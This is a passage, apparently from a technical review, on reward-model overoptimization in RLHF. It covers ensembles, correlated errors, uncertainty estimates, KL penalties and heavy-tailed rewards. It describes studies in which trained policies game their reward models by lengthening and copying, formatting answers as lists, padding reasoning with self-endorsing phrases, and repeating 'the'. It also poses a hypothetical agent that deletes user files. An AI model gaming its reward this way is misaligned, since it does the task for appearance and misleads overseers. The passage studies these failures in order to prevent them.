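In practice nobody knows the noise variances, and an ensemble estimates them poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71 percent. If the real noise levels are nearly equal, most of the measured differences in disagreement are due to chance, and penalizing disagreement adds noise to the ranking.

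### The experiment with flipped labels

Coste and colleagues reused the 2022 gold-model design with openly available models and 46,000 prompts. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In one version of the data, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to mimic the disagreement rate among human annotators, which is often about that high.

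Random label flips make real differences between responses look smaller, though they don't change which response wins most often. If the better response always wins, the reward model can keep widening the gap between their scores. If it wins 75 percent of the time, the gap that best fits the data is $\log 3$, about 1.1, and chance errors in the scores matter more when the gap is that small.

Each ensemble had five members, trained on identical data with different random seeds, so all five learned from the same flipped labels. Averaging can reduce errors that come from the seeds, but not errors that the flipped labels caused in all five.

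The researchers ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or about 8.4 nats. Without flipped labels, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models scored up to about 30 percent higher on the gold model than the average single reward model, and none of the three rules overoptimized. With flipped labels, the improvement reached 70 to 75 percent, and only the mean overoptimized.

In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and penalized rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times stronger to prevent overoptimization, and the gold reward suffered considerably. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. The ensemble also changed which responses the policy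 learned to prefer, so a much weaker KL penalty was enough. The result held with 35 percent of the labels flipped. With 25 percent flipped, it also held when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

The size of a percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. Coste and colleagues compared the final responses with those from single reward models, using gold scores to decide the winner. With 25 percent of labels flipped, the ensembles won this often:

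| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, penalized | PPO, mean | PPO, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging alone achieved most of the gain in best-of-n, while the penalty accounted for at least half of the gain in PPO. Ensembles of four or five members performed about equally well and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked.

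### A test with noise of known size

Banerjee and colleagues left the mean score unchanged and multiplied each response's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of its score across the reward models, so the policy moves less toward responses whose scores are uncertain. In one experiment, they trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, using the mean of ten reward models as the reward. A larger reward model provided the true reward. Under ordinary PPO, 29 percent of the policies ended up worse than the reference policy, compared with 5 percent under the new method. The average true reward was 0.31 under ordinary PPO and 0.34 under the new method, which is not a statistically significant difference.

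Another of their experiments isolates noise more cleanly. A language model gave each text a range of scores for aesthetic value, with a wider range if people would probably disagree. The training reward was a random number from that range and the true reward was its midpoint, so every error was noise of known variance. With scores from 1 to 100, final rewards varied 4.5 times as much between ordinary runs as between variance-aware runs. With scores from 1 to 10, noise levels differed much less from text to text and the ratio was only 1.8, which is what the example with responses A and B would suggest. However, variance-aware policies may have been safer partly because they moved less overall. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the KL penalty for that response 33 times stronger.

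### Cheaper relatives

Scoring with five reward models takes about five times as much compute as scoring with one. A method called WARM averages the weights of several trained reward models into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. The averaged model may reduce the effect of their individual errors, but it returns only one score, so it gives no measure of disagreement.

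*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges weights within a single reward model. It makes eight copies of each feed-forward block, trains them to specialize, and then combines them into one block. In PPO with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, the versions that used four or six specialized copies at a time generally had higher gold scores than WARM and the three ensemble rules. Merging reduced overoptimization, but gold scores still fell after their peak.

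Other methods share most of the network but keep an estimate of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compares four of them:

- several small output heads on one network
- several low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a large model
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network each time it scores a response
- a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a probability distribution over the final weights instead of one best value

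*RewardUQ* found no method that was best in every setting. The size of the underlying model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method. The paper measured accuracy and calibration on fixed comparisons and did not train policies, so it does not show which uncertainty estimate best prevents overoptimization.

The last-layer method computes its uncertainty directly. Let $z$ be the vector of features that the network extracts from a response, and let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the features of the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair. The uncertainty is

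$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = cI + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is a small constant. It is large when a response has features on which the training pairs rarely differed. Flipping a label swaps $z^+$ and $z^-$, which leaves $H$ unchanged. With fixed features, this version of the method therefore measures how much data bears on a response but cannot tell whether the labels were reliable.

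Bayesian reward models can extend the same idea beyond the final weights. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe each response by a few non-negative factors and multiply these by weights shared across all responses. Both the factors and the weights are random variables, and training pushes most of them toward zero. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons with 25 percent of the labels flipped and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. With one base model, their method reached 67.6 percent accuracy, compared with 61.1 percent for a standard reward model. With another, it reached 80.6 percent, compared with 67.5 percent.

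The method also discards most features, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from modelling uncertainty. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that discourages a reward model from predicting any preference with near certainty, reached 65.8 and 74.7 percent, more than half of the improvement in both cases. The test with flipped labels did not include an ensemble. On the original labels, an ensemble of three standard models gained only 0.7 and 2.1 points over a single one, while the Bayesian model gained 8.0 and 4.0.

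### Noise or unfamiliar responses

Researchers use disagreement among reward models to measure noise, meaning how much a score would change if they repeated the training, and to detect responses unlike the training data, where the reward model has to extrapolate. The second use would make ensembles a remedy for extremal Goodhart as well as regressional Goodhart, but it depends on the members extrapolating in different directions.

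The experiments support the first use better. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs, the same model wrote the candidates and the training pairs, so most candidates resembled the training data, and the cautious rules prevented overoptimization on their own. PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point, and the same rules had to be combined with a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. This comparison is only suggestive, because PPO also optimized harder.

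Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among ensemble members during PPO. Without flipped labels, the variance among members almost tripled when the policy maximized their mean, but rose only a little under the variance penalty. With flipped labels, it started much higher and then rose about 2.5-fold under the mean and 20 percent under the penalty. The policy may have been reaching unfamiliar responses on which the members disagreed, or familiar ones that one or two members happened to overrate, but the variance alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

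*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement among value estimates to measure uncertainty from limited experience, and disagreement among simulated annotators to measure uncertainty from noisy feedback. The method discounts rewards where either is high. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks with 10 to 30 percent annotation noise, it kept safety violations near zero, while violations under other methods rose almost in proportion to the noise. But the argument for the method assumes that uncertainty bounds the average size of the reward error, which would not hold if every estimate shared the same flaw.

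According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that the uncertainty estimates of a language-model reward ensemble were only weakly related to its actual errors. Choosing new comparisons where the ensemble was most uncertain worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the ensemble's members being too similar, because they all started from the same language model.

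## Errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that shared pretraining, the initial training on general text, makes an ensemble's members too similar. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining helped, but policies still found exploits that every member rewarded.

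### Varying the pretraining

The researchers, at Google, pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text that each copy read. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

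- summarizing Reddit posts, with rewards learned from human preferences
- replying as a helpful assistant, also with rewards learned from human preferences
- summarizing news articles accurately, with rewards from a model that judges whether one text follows from another

A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data, stood in for the true reward.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in best-of-n selection. Given the same 64 summaries, two models with the same pretraining picked the same winner 43 percent of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 26 percent of the time.

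The scores also show how much of the error comes from pretraining. On average, a model gave the summaries it ranked highest a score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The overestimate was therefore 0.25 when measured against models with the same pretraining, about half the 0.53 measured against models with different pretraining.

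Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five. These are the shares of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the starting policy, using 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean score:

| Task | Single model | Different fine-tuning only | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

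On Reddit summaries, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining reached 85.0 percent, about as good as a single model with 3 billion parameters. The combination rule mattered less than the pretraining, and the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it. On news summaries, ensembles helped only a little, and different pretraining hardly mattered.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. With the smallest reward models, the average scores for helpful replies were as follows, again with the larger T5 model as the judge:

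| KL penalty coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning only | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakened, the policy trained with a single reward model got worse immediately. With an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, the policy reached a higher peak and then declined, though by less. With larger reward models, the judge's scores mostly did not fall. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Evaluation with a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those data showed more overoptimization.

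### Exploits that fooled every member

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the starting policy's responses and the preference data. They found at least one on every task, and ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did not prevent any of them.

- On helpful replies, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent. In the preference data it was about 8 percent.
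- On Reddit summaries, the average length doubled, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- On news summaries, the policy wrote shorter texts with fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article.

Policies trained on the ensemble's mean followed the same trends as policies trained on its individual members. Coste and colleagues, using labels from a gold model, had found that conservative ensembles prevented overoptimization in best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their tasks and reached a more negative conclusion about ensembles.

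The copying exploit suggests how such errors arise. In the preference data, people slightly favored summaries that copied more from the post, so every member could learn that copying is good. But the data contained few summaries that copied far too much, so no member learned how much copying is too much. This combines causal Goodhart, since copying may only accompany quality, with extremal Goodhart, since the policy copies far more than the examples did. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

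The reward models' preference for lists is harder to explain this way, because lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies. Developers would not have discovered this preference from a simple count.

### Where shared errors come from

Members of an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons, so a mistaken label or a misleading pattern in the data affects them all. Members built on the same pretrained model can also inherit the same errors from it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored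 "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. Closing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both still differed from reward models built on Qwen. An ensemble built entirely on Llama would probably inherit Llama's preference, and its members would disagree little about it. One-word answers are a narrow test, though, and the bias may matter less for long responses.

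Mixing base models from different companies should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing an ensemble's weaker members with better ones may therefore make its errors smaller but more alike.

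### How much averaging can remove

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* puts numbers on this limit. Suppose that each of $J$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$. The error of their mean score, $\bar e$, has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

Averaging divides the independent part of the error variance, $1-\rho$, by the number of models and leaves the shared part, $\rho$, unchanged. With five models and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance of the average is 0.2 if the errors are independent and 0.68 if their correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, adding more models can never bring the variance below 0.6.

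The paper then asks how far this error can mislead best-of-n. Let $v$ be the variance of the mean error, and suppose that its extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution. If the ensemble chooses among $K$ responses, the expected overestimate of the winner is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

plus any constant by which the ensemble misjudges all responses to that prompt. The constant doesn't affect the choice. For $K = 256$, the formulas give these values:

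| Ensemble | Variance of the mean error | Bound on the overestimate | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, independent errors | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Five models, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited models, correlation 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The bound for a single model would be 3.3, so five models with correlated errors are only modestly better, and an unlimited number would improve on five by almost nothing. The bound grows slowly with search, rising by 41 percent when the number of responses is squared from 256 to 65,536. It is also loose, since the average overestimate in simulations with normally distributed errors never exceeded 56 percent of the bound.

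The last column of the table is the variance among the members' scores, which cautious combination rules use as a warning sign. Its expected value is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$, so it falls as the correlation between the members' errors rises. The five models with correlated errors therefore disagree less than the five with independent errors, and a penalty for disagreement would penalize them less even though their mean is much less reliable.

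In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven families. The models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models was 0.39. By the formula above, nine such models reduce the error variance only as much as 2.2 independent ones would, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6.

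A majority vote of the nine models would have been right about 94 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each model's accuracy or error pattern. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

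The variance formula explains why adding members soon stops helping, but not why true reward falls. True reward falls when the shared error favors worse responses, such as answers needlessly turned into lists. The best-of-n bound also assumes that the process producing the responses stays the same, or that the errors remain as well behaved if the process changes. Reinforcement learning can violate this assumption by moving the policy toward responses that all the members overrate.

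### What a very large ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a related result for policies trained with a KL penalty. Suppose each reward model comes from an independent run of the same training procedure, and let $\bar r$ be the average score over all possible runs. As the ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on its mean score approaches that of a policy trained on $\bar r$. The expected difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. A policy trained on $\bar r$ does as well as one trained on the true reward only if the models' errors average to zero across runs, apart from an equal shift in all scores for the same prompt.

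In the earlier example, nearly all responses have a true reward of 1, and one in a thousand has a true reward of 0. Suppose one of five reward models scores the bad response 2 and the others correctly score it 0. Its mean score is 0.4, well below that of the good responses, so training makes it even rarer. If all five score it 2, the mean is also 2, and the ensemble does no better than the single reward model did. The same would be true of 5,000 models that all made this error.

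Which errors can average out depends on what "the same training procedure" holds fixed. If only the fine-tuning seed varies, $\bar r$ keeps every error that comes from the shared pretrained model. If the pretraining seed varies too, errors peculiar to one pretraining run can cancel, but errors from the shared preference data remain. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' results, in which ensembles that varied the pretraining seed outperformed those that varied only the fine-tuning seed.

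Developers can't use the theorem to work out how many models they need, because its $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate is multiplied by a constant that can be as large as $e^{2M/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $M$ is the largest absolute reward and $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, that limit is about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run any experiments with ensembles.

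### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose five reward models all give an answer a score of 3 when it is written as a list and 1 when it is written as prose. People may prefer the list by 2 points, or they may find the two equally good and all five models overrate the list by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so their mean, their minimum and any measure of their disagreement are also the same.

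*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no analysis of the members' scores alone can reveal an error that they all share. Adding any pattern of differences between responses to their true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so the same scores are consistent with different shared errors. To detect these errors, developers need either an outside measurement of quality or an assumption about what shared errors look like. A method called CARE assumes that quality and shared biases are separate hidden causes of the scores, and its results depend on whether that assumption is right.

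An outside measurement, which the paper calls an anchor, has errors of its own. If developers subtract a single anchor's score from every reward model's score, the anchor's noise shows up in all the differences and looks exactly like an error that the reward models share. The paper's remedy is to use two anchors. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their errors. The ensemble's measured errors are then $\bar e - a_1$ and $\bar e - a_2$, and their covariance is

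$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar e - a_1,\ \bar e - a_2) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar e) - \operatorname{Cov}(\bar e, a_1) - \operatorname{Cov}(\bar e, a_2) + \operatorname{Cov}(a_1, a_2).$$

If the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's error, the last three terms are zero and only the variance of the ensemble's error remains. In a simulation where this variance was 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, while two such anchors gave 0.62. Turning the estimate into a guarantee for best-of-n requires comparing two responses to each prompt, which cancels any error that affects both equally. It also requires scores to stay within preset limits and each anchor's errors to average to zero for every prompt.

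These conditions are hard to meet. If the ensemble and both anchors overrate lists by the same amount, that error cancels out of the estimate, because its variance $s$ is added in the first and last terms of the formula and subtracted in each of the middle two. If all the shared error in the five-model example were of this kind, the method would estimate the variance at 0.08 instead of 0.68. Two language models are therefore a poor pair of anchors. An exact check of the answer and a held-out judge are a better pair because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

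### Tests on real models

The paper measured the errors of four reward models from three model families. Averaging the four models' scores reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would have. The true figure may be higher, because the paper measured these errors against a single learned judge, whose noise makes the reward models' errors look more alike than they are.

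Another test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with an exact check as the true reward. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and an ensemble of five reward models chose among them by mean score. At least one answer was correct for about 37 percent of the problems, but the ensemble chose a correct answer for only 10 percent. It still beat its individual members by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and it overstated the quality of its choices less than they did. None of the other rules tested, including CARE, the minimum score and a penalty for disagreement, was clearly better than the mean. The test was small, however, and correct answers were rare.

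The two-anchor method worked in principle on these problems but gave no useful guarantee. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

Finding suitable anchors for open-ended tasks is harder still. The paper compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on answers to the math problems but −0.21 on responses to open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank in opposite orders. At least one of them must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, and their scores don't show which.

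### Using an outside check in training

Developers can also use outside information to correct the reward directly, without first estimating how much error the members share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K without giving it the correct answers. Its reward depended on how likely an evaluator model was to reply "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. In the first experiment, the model served as its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, but with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to pad its reasoning with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

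Rentschler and Roberts then added three evaluators from other model families and averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities. This average is already cautious, because one evaluator that assigns "Yes" a very low probability sharply lowers the reward. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the model learned templates that most evaluators scored highly even when the answer was wrong.

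They also tested a single evaluator that was shown the correct answer on some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10 percent of the problems included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1 percent did. This small amount of outside information prevented a collapse that adding three evaluators had not prevented. The experiment used math problems with known answers. For tasks such as helpful conversation, developers would need people or another trustworthy source to supply the checks.

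## Exploits that lie close to the reference policy

Outside checks are scarce, so developers usually rely on the KL penalty to contain the remaining errors in a reward model. The reward model learned from responses like those of the reference policy, so its scores should be roughly right for a policy that stays nearby. The penalty works against exploits that the reference policy would almost never produce, but much less well against those it already produces now and then, because training can make them far more common without moving the policy far in KL divergence.

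In an earlier example, training raised a response's probability from one in a million to 1 percent. Suppose that this response is an exploit that scores 1,000 and that every other response scores 0. The average reward then rises by 10, and the KL divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

This KL divergence of about 0.08 nats is less than half of the 0.19 nats from picking the better of two responses. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the policy gains 10 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.008.

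Training would keep raising the exploit's share of responses past 1 percent. At the exact optimum of the penalized objective, a reward lead of 1,000 multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{1000/\beta}$, so $\beta$ would have to be about 108 to hold the exploit to 1 percent of responses. With $\beta$ that large, a real improvement of one point would raise a response's odds by less than 1 percent, and the policy would learn almost nothing.

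By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of $D$ nats can change the probability of any set of responses by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. For 0.082 nats the limit is 20 percentage points, so if the true reward always lies between 0 and 1, its average can fall by at most 0.2. KL therefore limits how often the policy behaves differently, but not how high the proxy reward climbs or how bad the new behavior is. A coding agent that deletes the user's files in 1 percent of sessions may be very close to its reference policy in KL.

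### Heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this example for heavy-tailed rewards. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$. The rewards are heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

which means that high scores become rarer more slowly than under any exponential. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The theorem holds that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget.

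The proof constructs such a policy. It shifts the rewards so that their mean is 0, then chooses a gain $c$ and a threshold $t$ larger than $c$. The new policy gives responses that score above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$, divided among them in their original proportions, and scales down the probabilities of all other responses so that they sum to $1 - c/t$.

The average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The construction moves a probability of $c/t - \bar F(t)$ from responses that average below 0 to responses that average above $t$, which adds at least

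$$t\left(\frac{c}{t} - \bar F(t)\right) = c - t\,\bar F(t).$$

The last term vanishes as $t$ grows, because the rewards have a finite mean.

The KL divergence is easy to compute because the density ratio takes only two values, one above the threshold and one below it. The part below the threshold goes to zero, since both policies put nearly all their probability there. The part above is at most

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

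If the tail is heavy, then for any positive $a$, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ is smaller than $at$ once $t$ is large enough, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is below $ac$. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows, while the gain stays near $c$ or above it.

Three distributions show how much the tail matters. The table gives the KL cost of raising the average reward by at least 10 with this construction:

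| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | Power law, $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ | Exponential, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$ | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats | 50,000 nats |

Under the power law, rarer and more extreme exploits gain the same reward with less divergence from the reference policy, whereas under the normal distribution they require much more. Kwa and colleagues show that for a power-law-like distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the gain can even grow while the divergence shrinks, if the share of outputs with reward above $t$ falls as $1/t^{0.8}$ instead of $1/t$.

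A language model can carry out this reweighting because it generates a response one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. The earlier formula for the optimal policy also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, because its normalizing constant $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, is then infinite for every $\beta$.

### What happens to the true reward

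The theorem shows that the proxy reward can rise without limit, but it doesn't cover the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed under the reference policy, its average can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. A policy can then have an enormous proxy reward and about the same true reward as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Despite the name, it corresponds to what *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls the weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure is useless, rather than the strong form, in which it does harm.

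The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow very large, in which case the true reward may rise too. They are more worried about setups that cap KL or adjust the penalty to keep KL near a target. These setups limit the total KL available for improving ordinary responses and exploiting the proxy. Once the policy has an exploit, it can gain more proxy reward by making the exploit more extreme than by improving anything else.

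Two experiments with artificial errors fit this account. In the first, Kwa and colleagues drew true values and errors independently from various distributions and ran best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. In most cases the errors had half the standard deviation of the true values. With normal errors, the true value of the selected draw kept rising. With errors from heavy-tailed distributions, it usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 draws and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection hardly improved the true value.

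The second experiment trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with PPO. The true reward was a reward model's score, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. An adaptive penalty targeted a KL divergence of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", then filled its responses with the word as the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward, a common precaution, would have prevented this.

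### Light tails are safe only if the errors are independent

Let the proxy reward be $V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are both light-tailed, they are independent under the reference policy, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

The outcome here depends mostly on whether the error is independent of the true reward. At a given penalty strength, an independent error does not reduce the true reward and only moves the policy further from the reference.

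A counterexample in the paper shows that it is not enough for the errors to average to zero at every true value. Let true values follow a standard normal distribution. Responses with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other responses have no error. A response can then score 4 either because its true value is 4, which is very rare, or because its true value is between −1 and 1 and it has a large positive error, which is much more common.

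The average true value is about 0.74 for responses that score above 1 but only about 0.32 for those that score above 4, so harder selection makes the result worse even though every distribution has light tails. At very high scores the average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the noisy responses those with a true value near 1 need the least noise to reach a high score. It approaches 1 very slowly. With either limit, no amount of optimization produces the exceptional responses that independence would have guaranteed.

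### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for Llama's responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. The sampled responses are the more relevant test because nobody uses random tokens as a reference policy.

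Sampling is a poor way to look for rare exploits. A set of 16,000 responses has less than a 2 percent chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in a million responses. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran a search that repeatedly changed the tokens of a 133-token string to raise Starling's score.

The highest-scoring string reached 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise average reward by about 0.026. (That gain implies that Llama's ordinary responses average −0.33, which the paper prints without the minus sign.) At the same KL divergence, a policy could instead produce only about the best two in every million of Llama's responses.

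The KL penalty works well against an exploit like this. A coefficient of about 0.002 would hold it to 1 percent of responses, compared with 108 for the one-in-a-million exploit. The coefficient needed depends on how much an exploit gains relative to how improbable it is. The one-in-a-million exploit gains 1,000 and has a log-probability of −14, while this one gains 2.6 and has a log-probability of −1,340, so even a very small penalty makes it hardly worth using.

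The search does not rule out exploits closer to the reference policy. It covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and it selected for high scores without also selecting for likelihood under Llama. An exploit in fluent text could score somewhat lower but give the policy a much better trade-off between score and divergence from Llama.

Later work mostly supports the finding of light tails, but also shows that tails are hard to measure. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied scores from a toxicity classifier instead of a reward model, and estimated a shape parameter that is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails that end at a maximum. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the parameter by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was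 0.009.

The tail estimates also depended on the scale of the scores. When Zhou analyzed the classifier's output as probabilities between 0 and 1, all four language models appeared to have heavy tails, with shape parameters from 0.9 to 1.2. After conversion to log-odds, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0. The heavy tails came from fitting the wrong kind of curve to scores that cannot exceed 1. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a tail model of this kind or check whether their estimates were stable.

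Tails also differ between prompts, and pooling samples can hide this. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated a separate tail for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 responses and found a wide range from light to heavy. These estimates are not directly comparable with those of Kwa and colleagues, because Hsu and colleagues scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. Their selection method uses the estimate for each prompt to set how cautiously it treats high scores.

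Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. With the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Penalties that weight large density ratios more heavily than KL does kept the gold reward stable.

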